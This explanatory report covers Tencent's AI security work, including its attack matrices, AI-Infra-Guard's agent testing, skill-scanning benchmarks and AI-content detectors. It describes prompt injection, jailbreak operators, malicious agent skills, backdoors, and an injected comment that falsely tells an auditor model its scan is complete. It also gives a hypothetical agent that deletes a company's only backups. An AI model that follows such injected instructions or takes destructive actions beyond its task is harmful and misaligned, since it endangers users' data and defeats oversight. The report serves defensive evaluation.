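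MITRE's AI framework, ATLAS, probably grew out of Microsoft's. The data file for *ATLAS* (2020) has a creation date of 23 October 2020, one day after Microsoft's announcement. MITRE did not launch the framework under that name until 2021, according to Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か* (2025).

ATLAS follows ATT&CK more closely than Tencent's matrix does. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, such as gaining access to a model, and is based on observed attacks and realistic demonstrations. Tencent's matrix is arranged by life-cycle stage, which is handier for engineers who want to know what could go wrong at their current stage of work, but it shows less of how an attacker would combine the steps. MITRE also keeps ATLAS current, with a new version in 2026, while the English text of Tencent's matrix includes no event after June 2020 and doesn't cover chatbots.

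Tencent contributed to a national *AI Security Framework*, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published in December 2020. Baidu, the security company 360 and others also contributed, and the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau guided the work. One of the authors is a Yang Yong, probably the head of Zhuque's department.

Zhuque has also written a book, *AI Security: Technology and Practice*. The lab mentions the book when describing itself but doesn't give a date or summarize it.

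### The 2024 report on large models

In late January 2024, four months after Tencent unveiled Hunyuan, the company published its *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024*. ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024) credits the report to Tencent Research Institute (the company's policy research arm), a school of Tsinghua University, a Zhejiang University laboratory, Zhuque Lab and the Hunyuan team. So by then the people who attack AI systems at Tencent and the people who build its models had worked together on at least one safety document, though this doesn't show that Zhuque had tested Hunyuan.

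According to Anderson's summary in *Tencent Report* (2024), part of the report covers ordinary security. Before launch, a developer should protect the model's source code and strengthen everything between the user's device and the servers. After launch, it should monitor the web pages, apps and interfaces that outsiders can reach. The report also covers leaks of private data and resistance to attacks on the model.

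The rest concerns value alignment, which would have been out of place in the 2020 matrix. Value alignment means getting an AI system's behaviour and objectives to match human values and intentions. The methods include training on people's ratings of a model's answers, selecting or correcting the training data, studying what happens inside a model, and scalable supervision, which aims to let people oversee systems whose work they can't easily check. Ding (2024) put value alignment in the headline, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics*.

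The report recommends modelling the overall risks of AI and building a systematic way to evaluate safety. Anderson mentions no test results for Hunyuan or any other model.

ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* notes that the report also highlights ten critical vulnerabilities of language-model applications compiled by OWASP, a foreign non-profit that publishes security guidance. OWASP's list began with prompt injection, a term that then also covered jailbreaks. It also included poisoned training data, insecure plug-ins, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its task requires.

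Tencent's interest in alignment continued that summer, though with a commercial slant. *2024大模型十大趋势* (徐, 王 and colleagues, 2024), a trends handbook with advisers from Tencent Research Institute, Tencent Cloud and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, listed alignment last of its ten trends. It described alignment as a competitive strength for products and as important to the future of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

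### Agents, tools and skills

In September 2025 Tencent Zhuque Lab published a list of the ten most common vulnerabilities in projects that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which AI applications find and call outside tools. The lab based the list on scans of thousands of these projects, from public marketplaces and Tencent's own businesses, which found more than 4,000 problems. Some were new kinds that came with AI, and others were familiar programming mistakes.

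Unlike the 2020 matrix, this list is based on counts of flaws. A common flaw may do little harm, however, and a scanner mostly finds the kinds of flaws its makers designed it to detect.

In January 2026 the lab turned to agent skills, packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. A skill that claims to make animated pictures or do arithmetic may also steal passwords, install ransomware or give an outsider control of the computer. The attacker can hide the malicious command in the skill's written instructions, where ordinary security tools don't look, or in an accompanying script. By June 2026 the lab was offering developers a pre-launch drill covering prompt injection, jailbreaks and the abuse of tools.

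Xuanwu's research on browsers and invented package names also concerns the software around a model.

### The lists side by side

The table compares the 2020 matrix, the 2024 report and Zhuque's articles on AI tools and agents. "OWASP" marks risks that the 2024 report covers through OWASP's list. "Not reported" means that neither Anderson's summary nor that list includes the risk, which is weaker evidence than "no" that the risk is absent.

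| Risk | Matrix, 2020 | Report, January 2024 | Zhuque's articles, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in supporting software | yes | yes | yes |
| Theft of models or data | yes | yes | yes |
| Data poisoning | yes | OWASP | no |
| Adversarial examples | yes | in general terms | no |
| Jailbreaks | no | OWASP | yes |
| Prompt injection | no | OWASP | yes |
| Agent and tool abuse | no | OWASP | yes |
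| Harmful content | no | implied by value alignment | no |
| Dangerous capabilities | no | not reported | no |
| Loss of control | no | implied by value alignment | no |
| Deceptive behaviour | only planted backdoors | not reported | no |

Software flaws and theft appear in every column. The most durable idea is that something useful from a stranger may contain something harmful. In 2020, Wu and colleagues demonstrated a model file that launched a calculator program when opened, to prove that it could have launched any program. The malicious skills in Zhuque's work operate the same way, except that the hidden part may be a sentence in plain language instead of code. In both cases, the first piece of advice is to check where the file came from.

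Jailbreaks, prompt injection and tool abuse are new threats that arrived with language models. They had little relevance to the image classifiers that dominate the 2020 matrix, because those models label pictures and have no instructions to override or tools to misuse.

Adversarial examples and poisoned training data have become less prominent, though cameras in cars can still misread a sticker. Zhuque writes its articles for people who install AI tools and seldom train models themselves. The lab still lists CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, among the places where it publishes, so it may be continuing the older work there.

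None of the three columns includes dangerous capabilities, a risk Tencent did not address publicly until Hy4. Synced raised an early version of this concern in 2019, about hackers using AI, but Zhuque and AI Lab had no reason to include it in a catalogue of attacks on AI.

### Who is the attacker?

Every attack in the 2020 matrix has a person behind it, sometimes someone the victim chose to work with. A company that rents out computers for training can plant a backdoor in a customer's model. When several organisations train a model together without sharing their data, one of them can submit poisoned updates, and whoever runs the central server may be able to reconstruct the participants' private data from the updates they send.

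The backdoor is also the closest thing in the matrix to a deceptive model. A backdoored model behaves well under inspection and badly later, as people fear an AI system that hides its real aims would, but someone put the behaviour there on purpose. Wu and colleagues do not consider whether training could produce something similar by accident.

Zhuque's newer work gives the model a different role but doesn't treat it as the attacker. "When AI Learns to Backstab", the lab's January 2026 article on skills, is about people who hide malicious instructions in plug-ins. Despite the title, the agent acts against its user only because it can't tell those instructions from legitimate ones. The four-layer scheme in Zhuque's 2026 technical report includes agents' behaviour, but mainly as something for an attacker to exploit.

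Only the 2024 report treats the model's own objectives as a possible source of harm. Alignment is a problem even without an attacker, because a model may learn the wrong goal from honest training. Suppose an agent told to free disk space deletes a company's only backups. With no malicious input or planted code, the fault lies in how the agent was trained or deployed. A test that only checks whether the agent obeys hostile messages would miss this failure.

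A security lab specialises in attackers, so it can reasonably leave such failures to others. But most of the remedies in the 2024 report are changes to how a model is trained, which only Hunyuan's developers can make, not Zhuque.

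## How does AI-Infra-Guard test an AI agent?

AI-Infra-Guard is Zhuque Lab's open-source testing platform. A user enters a network address, a piece of code, or the connection details of a model or agent, and the platform returns a list of problems and a security score. In their June 2026 technical report, Yang and colleagues argue that an agent can fail at four layers and that each layer needs its own kind of test.

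Take an online shop whose AI assistant answers customers' questions about their orders:

| Layer | What could go wrong at the shop | How the platform tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The server running the model is out of date or has no password | Fixed rules identify the software and its version |
| Tools | The tool that looks up orders has a flaw or contains hidden instructions | A language model audits the tool |
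| Agent behaviour | A customer talks the assistant into showing someone else's order | An attacking agent questions the assistant |
| Model | The underlying model helps with a dangerous request that someone has disguised | The platform sends harmful prompts, and another model judges the answers |

AI-Infra-Guard aims to use the test that needs the fewest resources to prove a problem exists. A language model could look for outdated servers, but fixed rules do it faster and give the same result every time. Those rules can't judge whether an answer is harmful. This division of work is sensible, but Yang and colleagues give accuracy figures for only one of their tests, the scan of agent skills.

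### Infrastructure: what is running, and which version?

The infrastructure scanner uses 107 "fingerprint" rules to recognise software and 1,443 vulnerability rules that cover 75 programs. For example, it recognises Dify, a platform for building agents, by the title or icon of its web page. It then sends another request to find the version and checks this against its list of known flaws. Tencent's *A.I.G*, the project's introductory page, gave higher totals in June 2026, with more than 100 programs and 1,600 flaws. Yang and colleagues point out that such counts describe the scanner's scope, not how well it works.

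Most scanners are built for version numbers such as 1.2.3, but llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, labels its builds b7824, b7825 and so on. Suppose a flaw affects every build before b7824, and the shop runs b10012. A scanner that compares the labels as text would place b10012 before b7824, because 1 comes before 7, and wrongly report the flaw. AI-Infra-Guard drops the letter and compares 10012 with 7824 as numbers.

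Its other conversions are riskier. The scanner treats the label "latest" as the highest possible version, but a server installed as "latest" a year ago may be badly out of date. It also treats a trial release such as 1.0.0rc1 as the finished 1.0.0, so it would miss a flaw fixed between the two.

The scanner sorts its findings by the strength of the evidence:

- **Verified:** the scanner requested a sensitive file and checked the reply. One rule counts a match only if the reply contains what looks like a real password or access key.
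- **Version-based:** the program's version falls within the range that a published warning lists.
- **Inferred:** the program is present and has a known problem, but the rule names no version. This applies to 87 of the rules.

If the scanner can't read a program's version, it reports every flaw it has on file for that program. An update in March 2026 added 281 entries for OpenClaw, so a fully patched copy with an unreadable version could trigger hundreds of warnings. Yang and colleagues claim "near-zero false positives" for this layer, which is plausible for verified findings but not for these warnings.

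Like many of the servers it scans, AI-Infra-Guard has no login, so Tencent warns users not to put it on a public network.

### Tools: a language model as auditor

An MCP server may contain a flaw that nobody has catalogued, so a language model has to read the code. The model first learns what the project does, then searches the files for flaws much as a human reviewer would, and finally rechecks its findings to remove false alarms.

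The auditor follows ten rules written in plain language. Each describes a kind of flaw, the code that may indicate it, and the cases the auditor should not report. For example, the rule on command injection covers text that arrives over the network and reaches a function that runs commands. The auditor ignores or downgrades cases that only someone already using the computer could trigger. Yang and colleagues devote much of each rule to such exceptions because these auditors fail mainly by over-reporting.

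If the source code isn't available, the auditor can test a running server. It has only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, so it calls the tools with test inputs and judges the replies. A reply containing a database's contents proves a vulnerability, but an input that tries to extract them doesn't, because the auditor wrote it. A live test can still miss a tool that turns malicious later. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Top 10 MCP vulnerabilities of 2025* (2025) describes one that behaves normally three times before it starts collecting information about the user's system.

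The auditor is itself open to prompt injection. A malicious author could leave a comment in the code telling it that the scan is complete. AI-Infra-Guard has three defences:

1. The auditor's instructions tell it to treat files and replies as untrusted data and never to obey them.
2. The surrounding software keeps this material separate, so that text in a file can't add a task or end the scan.
3. The file-reading tool refuses to open anything outside the project.

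The last two defences don't depend on the model's judgement, so they are stronger than the first. However, none of the three stops a well-written comment from misleading the model about the purpose of harmful code. The report includes no test of these defences. Zhuque strengthened them in a release on 21 May 2026, after its largest scans.

The best outside evidence on the MCP scanner comes from *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), a study that used 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. With GPT-4o as its model, AI-Infra-Guard caught all ten servers that ran malicious code at startup. It caught only four of the ten with misleading tool descriptions and two of the ten whose tools returned misleading results. A rival scanner, mcp-scan, caught four servers in total. Each AI-Infra-Guard scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, and the results varied from run to run.

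GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one would probably do better. All 120 servers were malicious, so the test can't measure how often the scanner raises false alarms.

### Agent skills and SkillTrustBench

The auditor mainly checks whether an agent skill does what it claims. Reading a password file may be normal for a skill that manages settings but is suspicious in one that makes animated pictures. Ordinary software first searches the package for warning signs. The model then examines the relevant files without running the skill and labels it normal, suspicious or malicious.

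To measure this, Zhuque and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built SkillTrustBench. They started with 62,652 real skills, added attacks to some, and ended up with 5,520 test cases. According to Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSecurer*, 2,863 are malicious, 1,014 suspicious and 1,643 safe. Yang and colleagues ran the same scanner with nine language models, six of which appear here:

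| Model inside the scanner | Harmful skills caught | Safe skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.7% | 6.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 99.7% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.2% | 3.0% |
| Hy3 Preview | 95.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% | 18.7% |

Hy3 Preview is Tencent's own model, so Zhuque has at least tried running one of its tools on Hunyuan, though that doesn't test whether Hunyuan is safe.

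The scores almost certainly don't come from all 5,520 cases. Those in every row exactly fit a test set of 390 harmful and 166 safe skills, 556 in all, and *Scan Before You Install* (2026) also uses a 556-case subset of the benchmark. If the scores do come from 556 cases, Claude and GLM differ by a single false alarm, 11 against 12.

The mix of cases matters even more, because about 70% of the benchmark's skills are harmful, probably a far higher share than in a real marketplace. The true share depends on how "harmful" is defined. Mecca and colleagues cite a study that confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380, but they found hidden vulnerabilities in more than 17% of the popular skills they examined.

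If 1% of a marketplace's 50,000 skills were harmful, then at the benchmark's rates the scanner with Claude would catch 499 of the 500 and wrongly flag about 3,300 safe ones. Only about one warning in eight would be correct. With Gemini, it would catch 482 and wrongly flag about 600. Claude tops Zhuque's leaderboard, but a marketplace with few reviewers might prefer Gemini.

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* (2026) makes a similar point about false alarms. It ranks scanners from other developers but leaves out AI-Infra-Guard. Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 24% of safe skills. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports a rate of 53.68% for a version of Cisco's scanner on the same benchmark, so the settings, the underlying model or the choice of cases can change a result a great deal.

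A scanner that scores well on SkillTrustBench may do worse on real attacks. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that their own scanner scored 0.966 on SkillTrustBench but 0.807 on malicious skills that researchers had collected from real marketplaces. The score combines missed attacks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines 13 public collections, also found that detectors did much worse on skills from unfamiliar sources.

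### Agent behaviour: conversation and planted tokens

Someone testing the shop's finished assistant may be able to talk to it but not see its code, so AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that plays a hostile customer. The agent first finds out what the assistant can do. Four workers then look for leaked secrets, misuse of tools, obedience to hidden instructions, and access to other people's data.

Each message costs money and counts towards usage limits, so Yang and colleagues limit the questioning. If the assistant lacks an ability, such as reading documents, the worker sends at most one light probe for the related weakness. Otherwise, the worker starts with plain requests and tries disguised ones only after a refusal. Once it confirms one case of a problem, it stops looking for more.

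This is efficient, but it can't measure how often the assistant fails. An assistant that leaks data in half of its conversations could get the same finding as one that leaks it in a tenth of them. A rarer fault may not turn up at all.

Where possible, the tester relies on planted tokens rather than a model's judgment. It puts a unique string on a web page it controls and tries to get the assistant to open the page. If the string appears in the reply, the assistant must have fetched the page, because it could not have obtained the string any other way.

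A similar test for hidden instructions gives weaker evidence. The tester asks the assistant to summarise a document that contains an instruction to write a certain marker. An assistant that obeys will write the marker, but an assistant that quotes the instruction to warn the user about it may do so too. The test for access to other customers' data uses no token, so someone has to decide whether the order on the screen belongs to another customer. Yang and colleagues class this evidence as subjective.

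The document test also takes a shortcut, because the tester pastes the document into its own message instead of putting it where the assistant would find it. *When MCP Servers Attack* found that how the material is delivered can make a large difference. Misleading material from a malicious server fooled Claude Sonnet 4 in all 15 trials when the surrounding program passed it on as a file, but in only two of 15 when another program put it straight into the user's input. AI-Infra-Guard's test may therefore make some assistants look safer than they are.

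### The model: attack success rate

The platform's last layer measures how well a model's safety training resists jailbreaks. One model prepares the attacks, the model under test answers, and a third judges the answers. The attacks use about 7,250 harmful prompts from 16 collections. More than 26 "operators" disguise these prompts or vary how the request is made. Some re-encode the text, some recast the request as role play, and others build up to it over several turns or try many variants.

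The result is an attack success rate:

*attack success rate = attempts the judge counts as successful / all attempts*

Suppose the shop's model faces 200 harmful prompts, with one attempt at each, and the judge counts 24 successes. The rate is 24/200, or 12%. Another 200 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different number. The usual estimate of the 95% margin is

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)*

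where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of attempts. Here it comes to 4.5 percentage points, so the model's true rate is probably between 7.5% and 16.5%. If a rival model fails 34 times out of 200, or 17%, the gap between the two could still be chance.

Some published rates rest on much smaller samples, as in *When MCP Servers Attack*, where each rate comes from 15 trials. GPT-4o followed a poisoned tool description in every trial in one program, but in only 6.7% of trials after the researchers replaced that program's standing instructions with those of the coding tool Cursor. The drop is clearly real, but 6.7% is one success in 15, which is consistent with a true rate of over 30%. The experiment also shows why a model's rate isn't enough to predict how an agent built on it will behave.

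Yang and colleagues call the success rate comparable across models, which is true only if the prompts, operators, judge and number of attempts are the same. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, and an operator that keeps trying variants may record this as a single success.

An average over all prompts can also hide the most serious failures. Two general collections supply nearly three-quarters of the prompts, while the collection on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has only 116. A model could do badly on all 116 with little effect on its average. Even a separate score for weapons would measure how often the model refuses, not how much weapons knowledge it has.

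### When the judge is wrong

The judge makes two kinds of mistake. It may miss a harmful answer, for instance because the answer is in code, or it may count a useless answer as a success. If *s* is the share of real successes it catches and *f* the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes, then

*reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)*

Suppose the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures. A reported rate of 12% would then mean a true rate of about 8%. The distortion is worst for safe models, because nearly all the attacks on them fail and every failure is a chance for a false alarm:

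| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 12% | 15.2% |
| 60% | 56.0% |

If a developer reduced a model's true rate from 12% to 2%, the reported rate would fall by only a little more than half. Testing more prompts would not help, because the judge would repeat its mistakes. People can correct the result by checking a sample of the verdicts to estimate *s* and *f*. Yang and colleagues let users choose the judge and offer specialised judges for particular harms, but they don't report how accurate any of the judges is.

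### Thousands of MCP projects and 50,000 skills

The same caution applies to Zhuque's large scans, because the lab doesn't say how many of the more than 4,000 issues from its September 2025 scan of MCP projects it checked by hand.

Zhuque's 4,000 issues should be read as suspected flaws. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes a different MCP scanner whose findings were right only 56% of the time. It did well on simple patterns and badly where a flaw depended on what the program later did with a value. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined more than 19,000 MCP projects and concluded that attackers could exploit only 4.1% of the flaws that AI had identified. At those rates, Zhuque's total would include about 2,200 real findings or about 160 exploitable ones, though its scanner may be better or worse than either.

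In April 2026 Tencent's Zhuque Lab scanned ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (Tencent Zhuque Lab, 2026) reports that 20 publishers had released 5,422 skills, and that one account had released 955 in three months. The lab suspects that some publishers generate skills from templates, a method attackers could also use to mass-produce malicious ones. It also found links to 29,196 web domains, any of which could be harmless or a channel for stolen data.

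These numbers describe opportunities for attack, and the lab doesn't give a total for malicious skills. Some of the percentages don't match the headline total. The lab says 27,818 skills, or 74.6%, requested network access, which implies a total of about 37,000, but the percentage it gives for the top 20 publishers implies about 42,000.

The most useful finding is a skill that had passed ClawHub's checks. It claimed to recover data for distributed computer systems, but it fetched data from a remote server, undid several layers of encoding, and opened the result in a way that could run any code the server's owner chose. Each step can be harmless on its own, but AI-Infra-Guard flagged the combination as dangerous. The remote server was no longer responding, so Zhuque simulated its replies to demonstrate the attack. The script was called "poc.py", and "poc" is a common abbreviation for "proof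 of concept", so it may have been another researcher's demonstration.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had stronger evidence that attackers were getting through. Between February and May 2026 it found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, two of which stole information from Macs. OpenClaw deleted all five.

Nobody has a reliable total of unsafe skills, because scanners disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three kinds of scan, and Tencent Zhuque Lab summarises the results for 67,453 skills. Of the suspect skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scan and 0.69% by all three.

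### Who else has checked the tool?

Tencent lists 19 papers that cite AI-Infra-Guard, but not all of them test it. *MCPGuard* (2025), for instance, only describes the platform in a survey of defences. It also isn't independent, since its first three authors appear among the project's academic partners. Of the outside work described here, *When MCP Servers Attack* gives the clearest measure of what the tool catches and misses.

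Keen Lab had some part in the project. In *Time for an AI Health Check?*, Tencent Zhuque Lab thanks Keen and the security teams of WeChat and FIT for their collaboration, but doesn't specify what they contributed. This is rare public evidence of Keen and Zhuque working together on AI security.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge some limits. For example, the jailbreak module checks only the structure of plug-ins that users add, so a malicious plug-in could run harmful code. But they don't measure how many flaws the infrastructure, MCP and agent tests miss, or how often those tests raise false alarms.

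They also credit Yong Yang with proposing automated tests for agents' "loss-of-control risks". Here the term covers tool misuse and agents that exceed their permissions, whereas in AI safety it usually means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The behaviour tests look for these problems by simulating attacks, so they would miss harm that an agent causes when no one is attacking it.

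## How does Zhuque Lab detect AI-generated content?

Zhuque first developed its detector of AI-generated text and images to improve the data that trains Hunyuan, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Launches AI-Generated Content Detection Tools for Images and Text*. Developers take much of their training data from the internet, where a growing share of the material is AI-generated. A model trained on too much AI-generated material can pick up other models' mistakes and produce less varied output.

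This is the clearest sign so far that Zhuque's work fed into Hunyuan, although it concerned data quality, not model safety. Pandaily places Zhuque under a "Hunyuan Security team", whereas the lab says it belongs to the Security Platform Department. Both could be true if the lab's staff also formed a security team for Hunyuan.

### From internal filter to paid service

Tencent opened the text and image detectors to the public on 17 January 2025 and said that video would follow. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) reported that Tencent's rivals Meta and TikTok had introduced detectors only in recent months.

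It's unclear when video detection became available. Product Hunt's *Tencent Zhuque AI Detection Assistant* already included it in July 2025, but a directory page, also titled *Tencent Zhuque AI Detection Assistant*, still described it as "coming soon" in August. The text detector handles Chinese and English, and SourceForge's *Zhuque AI Detection Assistant* claims that it does exceptionally well with Chinese. The website is free within limits, which a student reviewer reported in 2025 as 20 texts and 30 images a day.

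Companies can also buy the text and image detectors, under the names zhuque-text and zhuque-image. According to Tencent Cloud's *Calling the Zhuque AIGC Detection Model*, a guide updated in August 2026, they are available only to customers on the Enterprise plan of EdgeOne, a Tencent Cloud service. The customer's software sends a text or an image and gets a result within about ten seconds for text and about five for images. Images must be larger than 300 by 300 pixels and no bigger than 10 megabytes. The guide doesn't list a video detector.

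### What a score means

The guide's sample request asks zhuque-text to check the words "hello world". The reply contains these values:

| Field | Value | Tencent's description |
|---|---|---|
| labels_ratio, 0 | 0.0001 | share of human content |
| labels_ratio, 1 | 0.0001 | share of AI content |
| labels_ratio, 2 | 0.9999 | share of suspected AI content |
| ratio_confidence | 1.0 | overall proportion of suspected AI content |
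| softmax_confidence | 0.9274 | overall AI confidence |
| segment_labels | label 2, confidence 0.9274 | type and AI confidence of each segment |

In the guide's example, the detector rated "hello world" as suspected AI writing with 93% confidence. Two words give almost no evidence about their author, and programmers have typed this phrase as a first test for decades. The example is only meant to illustrate the format, but it also shows that the detector can give a high score on little evidence. The guide sets no minimum text length.

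The "ratio" fields matter more for longer texts, which the detector divides into segments and labels one by one. For example, it might label 600 characters of a 1,000-character article as human, 300 as suspected AI and 100 as AI. If it counts by length, the shares would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The overall proportion would probably be 0.4, since in the "hello world" reply it equals the sum of the AI and suspected AI shares. Tencent Cloud doesn't explain either calculation.

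Even then, 0.4 would not mean that AI wrote 40% of the article. 科技日报's *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026) illustrates this with an example from Pangram, an American detector that also scores texts in segments. Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, wrote an article, had AI polish it, and then had people edit it again. Pangram's older version rated it 100% AI and the new one 96%. The scores measured how much the final wording resembled AI writing, although the ideas and the first draft were Vicario's.

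Softmax turns a neural network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the confidence score of 0.9274 probably measures how highly the network rated one answer relative to the others. It would be a probability only if about 93 of every 100 texts with that score were AI-written, and the guide doesn't report checking this. The guide also doesn't explain why a text with 93% confidence counts as "suspected AI" instead of "AI", or where the line between the two labels falls.

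For images, the detector returns a single number between 0 and 1. The guide's example image scores 0.1484, so the detector rates it as more likely to be human-made.

### How predictable is the text?

A language model writes by predicting which word is likely to come next, so its writing tends to look predictable to another language model. Early detectors measured this with perplexity:

*perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)*

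Here *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities that the measuring model gave to each of the *n* words. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have a perplexity of about 2.8. If the last word's probability is 0.01 instead, the perplexity rises to about 6.3. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Early detectors also measured burstiness, the variation in the length and structure of sentences, because people tend to vary these more than models do.

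Researchers call such methods "zero-shot" because they need no training on examples of AI writing. The detector usually can't access the model that wrote the text, so it uses another model instead. *Leveraging Human and Machine Preferences for Zero-shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these methods give every word equal weight, so a word like "of", which is predictable whoever writes it, counts as much as one that helps show whether AI wrote the text.

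DetectGPT, from Stanford University, uses a subtler measure. It makes many small changes to a text and compares the probability of the original with the average for the altered versions:

*score = log p(original) − average of log p(altered versions)*

Machine-generated text already consists of likely words, so almost any change makes it less likely and the score is high. Changes to human writing can make it more or less likely. Even so, *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text using Temperature Sensitivity* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the statistics existing detectors rely on are often not enough. Perplexity, for example, can make a careful academic or someone writing in a second language look like a machine, because they may also choose predictable words.

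### Classifiers and watermarks

A classifier learns to distinguish human from AI writing from examples of both. It can pick up patterns that nobody has thought to measure, but it may also learn the habits of particular models. Fu Jiachen, of a research team at Nankai University, told China Daily (2025) that existing detectors resemble students who memorise practice questions and fail when the exam changes. The team built a test called MIRAGE from human texts and versions that language models had refined. Existing detectors' accuracy fell from 90% to around 60%. The team's own detector stayed above 85%, though the team had also designed the test.

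In theory, Fu said, a universal detector would need training data from every major model, which is nearly impossible because new ones appear so quickly. Pangram tackles part of the problem by having AI write a "mirror" of each human text, so that the classifier can't tell the two groups apart by subject. It then repeatedly trains the classifier on examples it is likely to get wrong. This resembles the adversarial training that won the defence track of the 2018 hacking contest.

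A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator's maker builds into its output. In one common design for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half, with a new split for each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone writing without the key would use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word passage. If the passage contained 130, the odds of that happening by chance would be less than one in 50,000.

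Watermarks are much stronger evidence than style, but only for generators that use them. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) introduced a Google portal that checks whether an image contains the watermark of Google's AI tools. An image without that watermark could still come from another company's model.

### Traces and mistakes in images

According to Pandaily, Zhuque's image detector checks for visible or hidden watermarks, content that defies common sense, and traces that people can't see.

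The examples of impossible content are a dog with wings and a cat smoking a cigar. These are weak clues, since a person can paint a winged dog or make one in an image editor. They also become less useful each year as generators make fewer mistakes.

The invisible traces come from the way generators work. Many build a small, compressed version of a picture and enlarge it, which can leave faint regular patterns. For example, when Zhuque adjusts the hue, saturation and brightness (HSV) values of pixels, AI images often show dense bright spots in textured areas, which the lab says real photographs lack.

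Such traces may be specific to one generator, and they can disappear when someone shrinks or compresses the file. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes how researchers therefore test detectors on generators missing from the training data, and on blurred, compressed or low-resolution copies. Newer test sets are harder. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses one called Chameleon, which has about 26,000 real and generated pictures from the web. Its generated images had passed a test of human perception.

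The same study also uses real photographs in which AI editors, including Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2, have removed or replaced objects. Zhuque's service is poorly suited to these edited images. Its SourceForge listing describes a tool that decides whether an image is "fully AI-generated or human-created", and zhuque-image returns one score for the whole picture. If someone added a weapon to a real photograph of a crowd, the score could not show which part was fake.

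Tencent has described its video detector only in general terms, saying that its training material included films and short videos. NVIDIA has been more specific about its own tool, which, according to the Chinese technology site Leikeji, checks a video frame by frame for statistical and frequency traces, with an accuracy of up to 92%.

### What Tencent discloses

Zhuque's text detector is a classifier trained on large collections of human and AI writing. According to Pandaily, it measures the overlap between a text and the output of AI models. That could mean that the lab has models write on the same subject and compares the results, or simply that the classifier looks for a resemblance to AI writing. Neither Pandaily nor Tencent Cloud mentions perplexity or text watermarks. The lab describes the technique only as "deep learning".

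At the launch, the lab reported training its image detector on 1.4 million AI-generated and human-made pictures. The later SourceForge description gives the figure as millions of images and videos, including photographs, paintings, posters and digital art. This variety should help the detector tell human paintings from generated ones. According to the same description, the detector covers the "major" generators, but none are named.

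The directory page from August 2025 lists the image detector's accuracy as "over 95%", without naming a test set or a source. The figure may come from Tencent, but accuracy alone doesn't show how often the detector mistakes real photographs for generated images. Suppose a detector made 50 mistakes on a test of 500 real photographs and 500 generated images, which is 95% accuracy. Its false positive rate would be 10% if all 50 mistakes were on real photographs, and zero if all were on generated images.

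Pangram, by comparison, publishes a technical report with a false positive rate of 0.0041% for English text. The rate comes from the company's own tests, but Pangram at least specifies the kind of error. Tencent Cloud's guide gives no error rate for either detector, even though it is written for paying customers. The replies also include no version number, so a customer whose text scores differently a month later can't tell whether Tencent has changed the model.

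Zhuque names no paper about the detector, and no equivalent of its SkillTrustBench has been found for AI-generated content. Public benchmarks exist for Chinese text, including *C-ReD* (2026), which is based on real-world prompts, and *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which goes beyond texts written entirely by AI. Results on either would let outsiders compare Zhuque's detector with others.

### Detection as attack and defence

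Detecting AI writing suits a security lab because people try to evade detection. 科技日报 describes tools that reword AI text to sound more human, and calls the result an endless cat-and-mouse game. *Fooling the Watchers* (Hao and Ying, 2025) describes a public contest Zhuque ran in 2025, in which entrants tried to get generated portraits past the lab's detector.

A public detector also helps the people it is meant to catch, because anyone can submit a text, check the score and try again. Keen Lab misled Tesla's rain detection in a similar way, using only the score. The student who reviewed Zhuque's website used it to find the paragraphs of an article with high AI scores and revise them. That may have been honest editing, but someone hiding the use of AI would do the same. The daily quota slows such attempts. At 30 free images a day, a single 50-trial round of Keen's search would take nearly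 two days.

The detector can also become less accurate even when nobody is trying to evade it, because developers keep making their models' output more natural. The usual remedy is to collect examples from each new generator and retrain the detector. Existing collections of test images lag behind the generators in use, so *Fleet* (2026) aims to make this quicker by adapting a detector from a few examples. Zhuque says it keeps adding models to its coverage, but doesn't say how long it takes to add one.

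## How reliable is AI-content detection in China?

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) judge detectors by the share of human texts they flag as AI (false positives) and the share of AI texts they miss. Tencent publishes neither figure for Zhuque's service, so both would have to come from outside tests.

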